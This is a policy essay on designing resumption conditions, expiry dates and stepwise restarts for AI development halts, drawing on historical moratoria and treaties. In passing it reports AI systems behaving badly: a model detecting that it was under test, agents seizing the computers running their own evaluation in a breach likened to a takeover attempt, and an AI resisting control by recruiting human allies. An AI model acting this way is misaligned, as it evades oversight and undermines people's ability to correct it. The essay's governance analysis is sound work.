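In 2011, teams in Rotterdam and Wisconsin made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on work that might make the virus spread more easily among mammals, to give the public time to discuss it and governments time to respond.

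The pause lasted a year. The researchers then declared that its aims had been met in some countries and nearly met in others. They said scientists should keep waiting wherever governments had not yet decided on the rules, including in the United States. Ending the pause country by country was sensible. But the people who wanted to do the experiments judged for themselves when it should end, and the virus was no less dangerous than before.

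In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more easily spread in mammals. The pause was to last until the government adopted a policy for such research. In December 2017, it adopted a policy that has experts weigh the risks and benefits of each proposal before it is funded, and lifted the pause the same day. It had already made exceptions for about half of the projects the pause stopped.

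This condition was easy to judge because anyone could see whether the policy existed. It required a decision-making procedure but no particular finding about safety, so a weak procedure would have satisfied it as well as a strong one. Critics soon objected that the reviews took place in secret. In May 2025 the president ordered a new suspension of federal funding for dangerous research of this kind until officials had written another policy. An AI halt that ended once a regulator was created would carry the same risk, so a drafter would need to specify what the regulator must require.

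### The Shuttle's three unmet recommendations

In February 2003 the Space Shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had damaged the wing during launch. The investigators listed 15 recommendations that NASA should complete before flying again, and the head of the agency promised to follow them all.

An outside task group checked the results in 2005 and found that NASA had not fully met three of them. It had not stopped the tank from shedding debris, made the orbiter tough enough to withstand debris, or developed a reliable way to repair damage in orbit. All three concerned the cause of the accident. The wording of two of them required NASA only to "initiate" a programme, so NASA could have claimed success by starting one. The task group judged whether NASA had achieved their purpose, which was the right standard.

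The task group added that these gaps did not mean the Shuttle was unsafe, and NASA launched Discovery in July 2005. A large piece of foam came off the tank again and missed the orbiter. NASA suspended further flights until July 2006.

The Shuttle then flew until 2011 without losing another crew, but this is only weak evidence that the decision was right. Two of the 113 flights before the halt had ended in disaster. Even if that rate had not improved, there would have been about a 68% chance that all 22 remaining flights, counting Discovery's, would return safely.

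### Halts that last too long and halts that end too soon

Of the cases here, the halt on whaling most clearly outlasted its stated reason, while the Shuttle's was most clearly lifted with its conditions unmet. Much of the difference comes from who could end each halt. Governments that opposed whaling lost little by waiting and had enough votes to block a change. NASA's leaders could order a launch themselves, and every month on the ground delayed construction of the International Space Station.

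AI companies are more like NASA, because they decide alone and fall behind competitors while they wait, as Anthropic acknowledged when it dropped its pledge to pause. A treaty halt that can end only with every major power's consent is more like the International Whaling Commission's moratorium. The same wording could therefore be too weak for a company and too rigid for a treaty. The recombinant DNA moratorium mostly avoided both problems, though its rules lagged behind the evidence for years. Expiry dates can help keep a halt from lasting too long, but they make a premature restart more likely.

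None of this shows how likely an AI halt is to become permanent. Two of the five halts in the table are still in force, and even if the five were a random sample, the true share of halts that last could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. But they are cases people remember, and people tend to remember disputes that never end. If 10 of 100 halts last indefinitely, and people remember nine of those ten but only nine of the other 90, half of the remembered halts will be lasting ones, although the true share is 10%. It is also unclear which halts should count as permanent, since California could still repeal its law, and which are comparable, since a year-long voluntary pause among a few dozen flu researchers has little in common with a treaty between great powers.

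Three of the five halts ended, so a conditional halt does not have to become permanent. But the cases give little support to Grace's confidence that a halt is unlikely to become permanent.

### Capabilities that some people would never allow

The critics assume that a halt should end. Some people disagree when it comes to certain kinds of AI, including 30% of Americans in the Future of Life Institute's poll. *What if we just didn't build AGI?* objects that people treat AGI as inevitable when there is an obvious, though not easy, alternative. The researcher Anthony Aguirre would build "tool AI" instead of systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability, and hopes it would provide many of the same benefits.

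In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz objects to plans that end with people handing control to AI systems. He thinks every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI in the first place. That need not be permanent, and he signed a statement that would allow the prohibition to end. But his objection is about who holds power as well as whether the systems are safe, so proof of alignment might not answer it.

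There is nothing wrong with a ban lasting forever if it was meant to. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, for example, deliberately has no clause on when states may start making such weapons again.

Carlsmith thinks that deciding never to build superintelligence would be a serious mistake. He also doubts that the choice will be available, because he thinks efforts to restrain AI will be too imperfect to last. He expects tool AI to involve larger sacrifices than Aguirre hopes. At his figure of 0.1% a year, other existential risks would add up to about 10% over a century and would exceed a single 20% risk from superintelligence after about 223 years. That comparison assumes that safe superintelligence would remove the other risks and that nothing else could reduce them in the meantime. The second assumption seems doubtful over two centuries.

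A drafter need not settle this dispute, but should avoid hiding a permanent ban inside a condition nobody expects to be met. Governments that joined hoping to restart development would eventually notice, as Japan did. If the parties agree that some capability should never exist, such as a system built to copy itself and resist being shut down, they can prohibit it in a separate article with no resumption condition. The article on larger training runs would then have its own test, and a developer could pass that test without reopening the argument about the permanent ban.

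## Setting expiry dates and scheduled reviews

A resumption condition has no effect until someone decides whether it has been met, and a review deadline does not guarantee a decision, as the International Whaling Commission showed after 1990. If the parties fail to agree by the deadline, the default determines whether the halt continues.

### Three default rules

Under a sunset clause, the halt lapses on a set date unless the parties renew it. Anyone who must consent to the renewal can therefore end the halt by refusing.

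Under the opposite default, the halt continues unless the parties agree to lift it, so a party that wants to keep it can veto its end. Scher and colleagues chose this rule for MIRI's draft treaty, under which either the United States or China could keep the halt in place on its own.

Under a third rule, the halt stays in force, but the parties must vote on it at fixed dates. Opponents can still veto a restart, but they cannot block one by keeping the question off the agenda.

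The table assumes five parties, each of which favours restarting with the same probability, independently of the others.

| Chance that each party favours restarting | Halt ends if all five must agree to lift it | Halt ends if a majority can lift it | Halt ends unless all five agree to renew it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 94% | 99.97% |
| 50% | 3% | 50% | 97% |
| 20% | 0.03% | 6% | 67% |

Whether a halt continues or expires by default can matter more than anyone's opinion of the evidence. If lifting the halt requires unanimity, five parties that mostly want to restart would fail to do so at two reviews in three. The halt would expire just as often if renewing it required unanimity, even if all five mostly wanted it to continue.

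The third rule requires a vote at every review. If each vote has a 33% chance of lifting the halt, lifting it takes about three reviews on average. Without that rule, if somebody calls a vote at only half of the reviews, it takes about six.

### How long repeated renewals last

If the parties renew a halt each year with probability 0.9, it lasts 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 years on average, counting the first year. The chance that it is renewed 20 times in a row is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. More than half of such halts would end by the seventh renewal.

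These figures assume that each vote is independent and that the probability of renewal never changes. Suppose instead that half of all halts have a 99% chance of renewal each year and the other half have an 81% chance. The average chance of renewal in the first year is still 90%, but 42% of halts now survive 20 renewals, and the average halt lasts about 53 years. A drafter who knows only that a halt has a 90% chance of renewal next year can therefore say little about how long it will last.

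The parties' votes may also depend on one another. If all five in the earlier example followed the same expert report and always reached the same view, they would lift the halt at 80% of reviews instead of 33%. A review body that every party trusts could therefore do more to prevent deadlock than changing the voting rule.

### Research on temporary laws

Legal scholars have studied sunset clauses mostly in national and state legislatures. Jacob Gersen, an American law professor, argued in 2007 that temporary laws are useful when legislators face a new risk and know little about it. They can act early and decide again once they know more. A temporary law also shifts the political work to its supporters, who must assemble a majority again to keep it.

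Sofia Ranchordás, who compared sunset clauses and experimental laws in several countries in a 2014 book, also sees a place for them in regulating new technology. But their benefit depends on a serious evaluation before the law expires, and legislators often add an expiry date mainly to win over reluctant colleagues.

From 1976, about three dozen American states passed laws setting expiry dates for public agencies, which would close unless legislators renewed them. The reviews took a lot of work and led to few closures, and about a dozen states later repealed or suspended their laws.

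Letting an AI treaty lapse by accident would do more harm than letting a domestic law lapse. A legislature can pass the law again within weeks, but governments would have to negotiate and ratify the treaty again while companies were already training larger models.

### Switzerland's five-year moratorium

In 2005, Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on genetically modified organisms against the wishes of the government and parliament (Marjanović, 2026, *New initiative wants to ban genetically modified meat*). Parliament has since extended it several times. The latest extension, from 2025, keeps the ban on growing genetically modified crops until the end of 2030 (Swissinfo, *Swiss anti-GMO initiative handed in at Bern*), by which time the moratorium will have lasted 25 years.

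Evidence about food safety did not end the Swiss moratorium on genetically modified crops. Reviews by major scientific bodies have found no credible evidence that approved genetically modified foods are more dangerous to health than conventional ones, as Le News' *Swiss anti-GM initiative gathers enough signatures for a vote* (2026) notes. But opponents also worry about herbicide use, seed diversity and the power of companies that own patents. Because the moratorium did not specify what would settle any of these questions, parliament could extend it each time for whichever reason had the most support.

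The dates were still useful because elected politicians had to defend the halt in public every few years, and the approaching deadline has made both sides say what should replace it. The government proposed new legislation in 2025. Opponents answered in February 2026 with a popular initiative that would require a risk assessment of every genetically engineered organism, along with labelling.

### An American budget clause on embryo editing

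Since December 2015, a clause in the yearly US budget has stopped the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering clinical trials in which scientists deliberately give a human embryo a heritable genetic change. Such trials need the FDA's permission, so the clause blocks privately funded ones too. It also blocks a technique that Britain has allowed since 2015 to prevent some inherited diseases.

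The clause lapses each year unless Congress renews it, but in practice it has worked much like a halt that stands unless lifted. It is a few lines in a bill that funds much of the government, so a legislator who wants only to remove those lines has to win a fight over them during budget negotiations or vote against the whole budget. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped the clause, and the full committee restored it within weeks. The renewal of an AI halt should have its own vote, because the halt could become just as hard to end if its renewal were part of a larger trade or defence package.

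### Antarctica after 2048

The ban on mining in Antarctica has no expiry date, though people often say it expires in 2048. The 1991 protocol to the Antarctic Treaty bans all mineral activity except scientific research. Until 2048, changing the protocol requires the unanimous agreement of the states with voting rights under the treaty. From then on, any of those states can call a review conference, which can adopt changes by a majority that includes three-quarters of the 26 states that had voting rights in 1991.

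All 26 must then ratify a change before it takes effect. If each had an independent 95% chance of ratifying, there would be only a 26% chance that all of them did. The protocol also keeps the mining ban in force until binding rules on mining exist. This provision is useful to copy because it prevents a gap between the end of the old limits and the start of new ones.

Under the protocol, any state may leave with two years' notice if a change that the conference adopted has not taken effect within three years. Other members therefore have at least five years to find a compromise.

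### How arms treaties end

The appendix to Finke's paper covers several arms treaties with different rules on duration and withdrawal.

| Treaty | Duration | Notice to leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | About 14 years, then until a party ends it | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, then a decision on extension | Three months | Extended without limit in 1995; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
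| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | Three months | No state has withdrawn |
| START, 1991 | 15 years, with five-year extensions | Six months | Expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | Ten years, with one extension of up to five | Three months | Extended in 2021; Russia suspended its participation in 2023; expired in 2026 |

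(Finke's appendix gives 24 years for the naval treaty in one place, and six months' notice for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Both are slips.)

New START ended because its last permitted extension ran out, although the danger from nuclear weapons remained. When the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty met for their scheduled decision on extending it, they made it permanent. A fixed date therefore doesn't reliably favour either keeping or ending an agreement.

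The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had an unlimited term, but it still ended because either country could withdraw by citing extraordinary events that threatened its supreme interests. If an AI halt depends on two countries, a withdrawal clause would let either one end it, even if the halt continues by default.

### Finke's recommendation

Under Finke's proposal, the agreement would run for five years, during which the parties would have to set up a new organisation to propose the conditions for resumption. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Any state could leave on four months' notice by citing extraordinary events.

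Finke's model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, under which governments committed to research and agreed on binding limits two years later. Because AI develops much faster, Finke reverses the order, so the parties set limits first and work out later how to relax them.

The notice period for withdrawal is based on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement obtains enough chips to catch up. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members that left on four months' notice might still stay ahead. Most of the 86 international agreements in a study Finke cites require longer notice. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if there were no plausible outside rival.

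The weak point is the vote after five years. Finke assumes that the NATO states and China sign, which makes 33 parties. Even if each had an independent 95% probability of accepting the proposed conditions, all 33 would accept only 18% of the time. If any refused, the parties would have to agree on an extension or the halt would end. A single government that wanted to resume could reject both the conditions and the extension, then wait for the halt to end. Finke suggests letting a named subset of the parties decide, which seems close to essential with this many parties. The recommendation also leaves open what happens if seven years pass without agreed conditions.

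### A ten-year stop built into chips

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper on a "hardwired" pause of perhaps ten years. William Fithian, a statistician, and Wesley Holliday, a philosopher, explained it in an interview with Nautilus. Under the pause, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which run finished models but restrict the operations that training needs. Some of these chips could run only approved models.

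Governments would register the existing training chips and check how their owners used them. Fithian thinks large-scale cheating would be hard to hide, since training GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can verify that the other is pausing too. Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen add that inference-only chips would gradually replace the existing ones (*Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, Mint).

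Finke's five years are time to write conditions, whereas the ten-year length of the hardwired pause depends on how long the physical barrier would hold. The *Mint* article says it could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Carlsmith cites a rate at which the computation needed for a given performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about three after ten years. If the pause slowed progress so that each halving took two years, the run would still need only about 3,100. Inspectors would find either number far harder to detect than 100,000, so the parties should review training efficiency well before the tenth year.

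The parties could combine the two proposals, holding Finke's vote after five years while the chips prevented anyone from starting a large run the next day. A lapse in the law would then do less immediate damage, because manufacturers would have to make training chips again before large runs could resume. A justified restart would be slow for the same reason. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday suggest internationally governed sites where researchers could use training chips for declared, transparent work, which would preserve some ability to gather evidence. They also warn that the owners of approved models could become privileged monopolists. Those companies would then have a financial reason to support every renewal.

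### Preparing for the expiry date

Developers who expect a halt to end on a known date can buy chips, build data centres and plan training runs in advance. Finke adds that everyone with a stake in the outcome can coordinate their lobbying of governments around that date. A short halt, such as a six-month ban on training, may not even delay developers' next large models. *Pause For Thought* reports that most participants in the 2023 debate expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for those models anyway.

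Stockpiling can also weaken a halt before it expires. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between two countries that both comply while their computing power keeps growing. As it grows, a country that cheated would reach the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the other less time to respond. In this model, halving the cost of monitoring makes cooperation sustainable until about month 32, while doubling it makes cooperation unsustainable from the start. A review date therefore has to come before monitoring becomes inadequate, even if researchers need longer to solve alignment.

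The best reply to the objection is to extend the halt to preparations, by limiting chip production or total computing capacity as well as training. The hardwired pause does this directly. A less restrictive agreement could require parties to declare their chips, and could delay expiry if stocks exceeded a set amount.

A pause can reduce risk even when computing power is growing. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a 12-month pause at the start of the scenario adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard while the developer waits, but cuts 0.201 from it afterwards. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard, so the pause raises that chance by about 19%. A pause that begins after month 12.8 increases the risk, because the developer then spends the year holding a more dangerous model. The result for early pauses assumes that danger rises in proportion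 to the speed of progress. If it rises faster, the jump after the pause could cancel the gain.

### When renewal becomes routine

Switzerland's moratorium and the American budget clause support the worry that legislators will renew a halt out of habit. Repeated renewal can be justified, since the danger may still be there, but it is a fault when nobody has to say which danger remains and what would remove it.

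The agreement could require the review body to report on each resumption condition before the vote, so that governments would have to explain any renewal that contradicted the report. It could also require a larger majority for each successive renewal. Suppose each of five parties has an independent 80% chance of supporting each renewal. With a simple majority, the halt would be renewed three times in a row with 84% probability. If the first renewal needs three votes, the second four and the third all five, that probability falls to 23%.

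Requiring a larger majority for each renewal would end some halts that should continue, because the number of earlier renewals is no evidence that AI has become safe. The requirement makes sense only after the review body has found that the conditions for resuming development are met.

### Tying the date to evidence

An expiry date alone is no evidence that restarting is safe. In the earlier example, where the risk starts at 20% and halves every five years, a five-year sunset would allow a restart at 10% risk and a ten-year sunset at 5%. If safety research made no progress, both would allow it at 20%. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* makes the related point that in its simplest case, with no growth in computing power, a pause in which nobody learns anything only adds exposure to the existing model.

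A date can still be set for people to review the evidence. In the clause below, the default depends on what they find, and the numbers are placeholders.

> The review body shall publish its findings on each resumption condition six months before the fifth anniversary of this agreement, and every two years after that. If it finds every condition met, the halt ends on the next anniversary unless two-thirds of the parties vote to extend it for two years and publish their reasons. If it finds any condition unmet, the halt continues. If it publishes no findings, the halt continues for one year, during which the parties shall appoint a new body.

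While a condition is unmet, nobody can end the halt by refusing to renew it. Once all the conditions are met, a small minority can no longer keep it going. The parties could still end the halt early by unanimous consent, which the law of treaties allows.

The clause moves much of the political fight to the review body's findings and the appointment of its members. Large powers might also refuse to let smaller states outvote them on an extension. If they insisted on a veto, they would have to choose whether it applied to continuing the halt or to ending it. That choice could also depend on the findings, with each large power able to veto ending the halt until the review body found that all the conditions were met.

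## Restarting in steps, and stopping again

Once a review body finds that the resumption conditions are met, it must still decide how much work may restart, with many options between a full halt and a full restart. A halt on stronger models need not affect existing ones. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) points out that if companies stopped building more powerful AI tomorrow, people could still use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and researchers could still study them. Companies can also stop only part of their work. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had paused 25% of its production engineering projects to free engineers for security work, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

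In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* notes that they asked for preparation and did not call for a slowdown at that point. A stepwise restart would need the same tools, because someone has to set the pace and check that every developer keeps to it.

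### Raising the compute cap one step at a time

A stepwise restart repeats five actions.

1. The review body raises the compute cap by a set factor, such as three or ten.
2. A developer trains a model up to the new cap in a monitored facility.
3. Auditors evaluate the model.
4. The model stays on hold for a set period. A few people use it under close monitoring, and nobody trains anything larger.
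5. The body decides whether to allow wider use, raise the cap again, extend the hold or restore the earlier cap.

The hold gives people time to find failures that tests miss. For example, limited internal use exposed new problems in OpenAI's model for long tasks. Anthropic bars using a new model for capabilities research in its first 14 days, which is a very short hold.

Each step also needs a default for unclear results, which should be to leave the cap where it is. Rodriguez reports that, around half the time, GPT-6 Astra detected that it was being tested. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

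With smaller steps, each new model resembles the last one more closely, so earlier results are a better guide, but the body also has more chances to make a mistake. Raising the cap from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP takes three tenfold steps or seven threefold ones. If every decision had an independent 3.5% chance of approving a dangerous model, the total risk would be 10% over three steps and 22% over seven. The threefold steps would be safer overall only if each carried a risk below about 1.5%. They would also take longer, about seven years instead of three if each step lasted a year.

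### Overhang

A compute cap limits how many operations a developer may use, but better algorithms achieve more with the same number. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year, a fixed amount of compute will achieve as much after five years as 243 times that amount would today (3⁵). If they improve 6-fold a year, the multiple is about 7,800.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | After one year | After two years | After five years |
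|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 1.5 | 2.25 | 7.6 |
| 3-fold | 3 | 9 | 243 |
| 6-fold | 6 | 36 | 7,776 |

The eight-month halving time that Carlsmith cites is equivalent to about a 2.8-fold improvement a year. Cheaper chips would increase the effect for a developer with a fixed budget. At PauseAI's figure of a doubling every 2.5 years, the same budget would buy four times as much computing power after five years, raising the 243-fold gain to 972-fold.

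A full restart would release all of this at once. Fithian estimates that GPT-6 Astra's training used at least 100,000 chips for four months. If each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the run took roughly 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 400 times MIRI's proposed ceiling. If governments held training at the ceiling for five years and then lifted every limit, a developer could repeat a run of that size with algorithms 243 times better, for a combined jump of nearly 100,000-fold.

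A halt would probably slow algorithmic progress too, but nobody knows by how much. If the rate fell to 1.5-fold a year, the five-year gain would be 7.6-fold instead of 243-fold. However, AI systems can already run useful experiments on very small models, as Anthropic's automated researchers did, and a ban on such work would be hard to enforce.

The review body could measure how quickly training methods improve by having engineers train a small model to the same score each year, using the best known methods, and record how much computation they needed. The result would be approximate, because some improvements only help large models.

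The body needs this figure to choose the size of a step. If algorithms improve threefold during the year that a step takes, tripling the cap strengthens models as much as a ninefold increase would have with the old algorithms. A body that wanted only a threefold increase should leave the cap unchanged. Starting at 10²⁴ FLOP, it would take six threefold steps to pass the equivalent of Astra's training run if algorithms did not improve, but only three if they kept improving threefold a year. Even under a fixed cap, models would become more capable each year without anyone approving the increase.

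### OpenAI's proposal for capability limits

Limiting capability directly would avoid this problem. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers might agree, with a new organisation's backing, to cap the annual growth rate of frontier capability. OpenAI returned to the subject on 30 November 2026 in a post by Altman and Brockman, *People must remain in control of the future*.

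The post proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. These limits can rise as confidence in safety techniques grows and as people's own abilities improve. The post also proposes that developers be required to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Alignment assurance alone would not remove the limits on superintelligence. OpenAI intends them to apply even to a perfectly aligned system, because a system far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control.

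To measure capability, OpenAI suggests perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N).

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three words, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity is better.

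Perplexity has an advantage over counting operations because it improves whether a developer uses more chips or better algorithms. But companies can compare scores only if they use the same text and none of their models has seen it in training. OpenAI's published figures are for its base models, which have not yet gone through reinforcement learning. That later stage can add dangerous abilities without improving text prediction. Usefulness can also diverge from raw intelligence. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz judges that GPT-6.2 Astra has the intelligence but regressed on many forms of usefulness. A perplexity score also doesn't show how far a model exceeds human ability, which the first principle would limit.

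OpenAI wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. This is a sensible first check because it would give developers a commercial reason to keep models' reasoning readable, and GPT-6 Astra's decline on this measure suggests they need one. But Brockman and Pachocki both warn that written reasoning may become a less useful check. A model could also be easy to monitor and still be misaligned, so passing this check should not be enough to pass every later threshold.

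The post sets no threshold values and names nobody to judge whether a developer has met them. Altman called it "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). He expects monitorability and alignment to limit progress for now, but thinks society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people to let AI become. The proposal builds on a 22 November essay in which Pachocki called for shared measures of progress and monitoring, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

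### Christiano's case for slowing now

In three public lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano argued that developers should probably slow down now so that they can stop later. He leads the Alignment Research Center, helped invent a standard method of training chatbots from human feedback, and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September, but he was speaking only for himself.

Paul Christiano thinks that AI systems may soon automate most AI research, causing capabilities to rise very fast. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises an interview in which he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three if nobody slows down, and said that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control it. Developers would therefore probably have to slow down partway through, which he fears they could not do safely. If a company paused with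 a dangerous model in hand, somebody could steal the model or the methods behind it, and the company would then be racing the thief. Its managers might also fail to notice a problem. Christiano therefore wants companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their weights and research secrets, and to use the time to improve governance and risk management.

Under this argument, the condition for resuming is that developers can stop when they need to. This ability is much easier to test than alignment. Hired attackers could try to steal a model's weights, developers could rehearse shutting down every copy of it, and inspectors could plant a problem and time how long staff take to report it.

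But being able to stop helps only if people recognise the danger in time, and it doesn't show that the next model is aligned. It is a good condition for the early steps of a restart but too weak for the last ones. Even its security requirement may be impossible to meet for some models. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz thinks it seems impossible to protect a model from a hostile state once it runs across several large cloud services, though a company has at least some chance of protecting a model it keeps internal. He also thinks people worry far too much about rivals simply catching up during a pause. A stepwise restart should therefore keep each new model at a few secure sites until its hold ends.

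Christiano's estimates of the danger have changed quickly. In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). By mid-November, after seeing AI's rapid progress in mathematics and computer science and evidence from Anthropic and METR that development had roughly doubled in speed, he said the one-year risk was more like 10% than 1%. He calls any such number a subjective opinion. Infobae also cites Gizmodo's observation that urgency helps some AI safety organisations raise money, though Gizmodo thought it cynical to stop at that explanation. The ability to stop development is worth a good deal whether the one-year risk is 4% or 10%, so the case for it does not depend on the exact figure.

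### Keeping a margin below the dangerous level

Breakout time is how long someone who abandons an agreement would need to get from what it permits to something dangerous. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's uranium and centrifuges so that it would need at least a year to produce enough material for a bomb. A cap on AI could work the same way. The review body would estimate how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from permitted models to dangerous ones, and set the cap low enough to leave time to catch that team.

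If a dangerous model needs M times as much effective computation as the cap allows, and a secret project can increase its own effective computation by a factor g each year, the breakout time in years is

T = ln M / ln g.

With M at 1,000 and g at 10, T is three years. Raising the cap tenfold would reduce T to two years. If somebody published a method that made training three times as efficient, T would fall from three years to about 2.5, and the body would have to cut the cap to a third of its level to restore the margin. Rules that allow the body to raise the cap in steps therefore also have to allow it to lower the cap.

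The formula is probably optimistic for AI. Unlike enriched uranium, a strong model helps its owner build a stronger one, so g rises with the cap. M is also unknown, and if it were 100 instead of 1,000, an intended three years would be two. For this reason, advocates of applying breakout time to AI want a target of at least two to three years, to be confident of one. Some would even delete the weights of the strongest existing models, but rivals could still start from the strongest model whose weights are already public.

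Such a margin helps only if governments use the time it gives them to respond, and it can also disappear. After the United States left the Iran deal in 2018, Iran enriched uranium well beyond the deal's limits.

### What should trigger a renewed halt

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, set out an early five-step scheme for stopping repeatedly.

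1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Each time a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers receive a warning and pause related work.
4. Researchers analyse the capability, and developers put precautions in place.
5. Work resumes only once it meets certain safety thresholds.

The paper describes four versions. In the first three, developers act voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, or hire a single auditor whose findings bind them all. In the fourth, a law requires them to test and pause. The paper calls the scheme promising but warns of practical and legal obstacles, especially competition law. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 resembled the second step of the scheme, but no rule required its competitors to take the third.

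Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed something similar. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* reports that companies would give new models to a US standards body 30 days before launch and could slow down together if the body found major risks. A review that close to launch would be too late for the most serious incidents of 2026, which happened during tests and training.

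A drafter should therefore include triggers that do not depend on a launch or a failed test. The Hugging Face breach is a useful guide. Christiano thinks it followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, because the agents gained control of the computers running their own evaluation. He thinks the main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or aim for a complete takeover.

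| Event | What stops at once | What allows it to restart |
|---|---|---|
| A model enters an outside system without authorisation, or interferes with its monitors or graders | Training and use of that model and its descendants | Investigators find the cause, and testers cannot reproduce the behaviour after a fix |
| Someone steals a model's weights or important training methods | Increases in the cap for everyone | The body recalculates the breakout time and resets the cap |
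| Monitors miss more than a set share of planted sabotage | Use of the models they watch | The monitors pass a new test |
| A model far exceeds the forecast for a dangerous ability | The training run | The body approves safeguards for the higher level |
| A shutdown rehearsal takes longer than allowed | Frontier training at that company | The company passes a repeat rehearsal |

The parties should agree in advance on what would trigger another halt and who may order it. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's warning that an AI system resisting control could recruit human allies and create confusion about who was to blame. People might not know whether they were seeing a problem with AI or a government abusing its powers. An order to stop would be more credible if it followed a published rule.

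Automatic triggers will sometimes stop work for no good reason. If each of the five triggers had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm every month, the chance of at least one unnecessary stop in a year would be about 70%. Frequent long stops would encourage developers to hide problems and governments to weaken the triggers. Inspectors should be able to stop a single model immediately, and the review body should then have to rule within weeks. A halt covering every developer should need a decision by the whole body, unless weights have been stolen and waiting would make the loss worse.

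### Research that can continue

During a renewed halt, people could keep using models that the trigger does not affect. Researchers could continue to study those models, work on interpretability and monitoring, and run small experiments below the cap. The model that caused the halt may be the best evidence of what went wrong, so auditors should have access to it inside a closed facility, and the developer should not delete it unless nobody can keep it secure.

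Research that makes training more efficient is harder to deal with. Christiano would pause it, and continuing it would shorten the breakout time. But alignment research can also make models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano helped invent, came out of work on making AI do what people want, and companies then used it to build better chatbots. A rule allowing "safety research" would leave the review body arguing about researchers' intentions. The body could instead limit the computation and models that any project may use, and review methods that greatly improve efficiency before anyone publishes them.

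### A sample clause

The following clause is an illustration, and every number in it is a placeholder. It assumes an existing cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

> The review body shall permit a developer to train one model with up to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for testing only, if independent challengers have failed to refute the developer's safety case, auditors who find 90% of hidden aims in test models find none in its largest permitted model, and hired attackers have failed to steal its weights. No member of the body may have a financial interest in any developer. The body shall rule within 90 days, and if the evidence is inconclusive, the existing cap remains. Each party's legislature must also approve the first permission, after a citizens' assembly has reported. Auditors shall test the new model for three months and observe its limited use for six months. The body shall then allow wider use, extend the observation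 or restore the earlier cap. Each year it shall adjust the cap for improvements in algorithms. Training and use of a model shall stop at once if it enters an outside system without authorisation or interferes with its monitors, or if anyone steals its weights. The body shall rule within 30 days, and the stop continues until it does. Research below the existing cap may continue. The parties shall review this clause every two years.

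Several of these choices are debatable. As with the earlier auditing clause, no developer could meet the 90% requirement today. The model at this first step would use far less computation than GPT-6 Astra did, so someone who thinks the danger is moderate could reasonably ask for 60% here and keep 90% for later steps. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably object to letting developers start moving towards superintelligence at all.

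Requiring a vote in every legislature gives each party a veto over the first step. Drafters who fear a permanent halt could require approval from only most of the parties, but a major power might then refuse to join. Requiring the vote only for the first step makes later steps faster, but those steps are more dangerous. The parties could require a second vote before the cap rises above the level of the strongest model that existed when the halt began.

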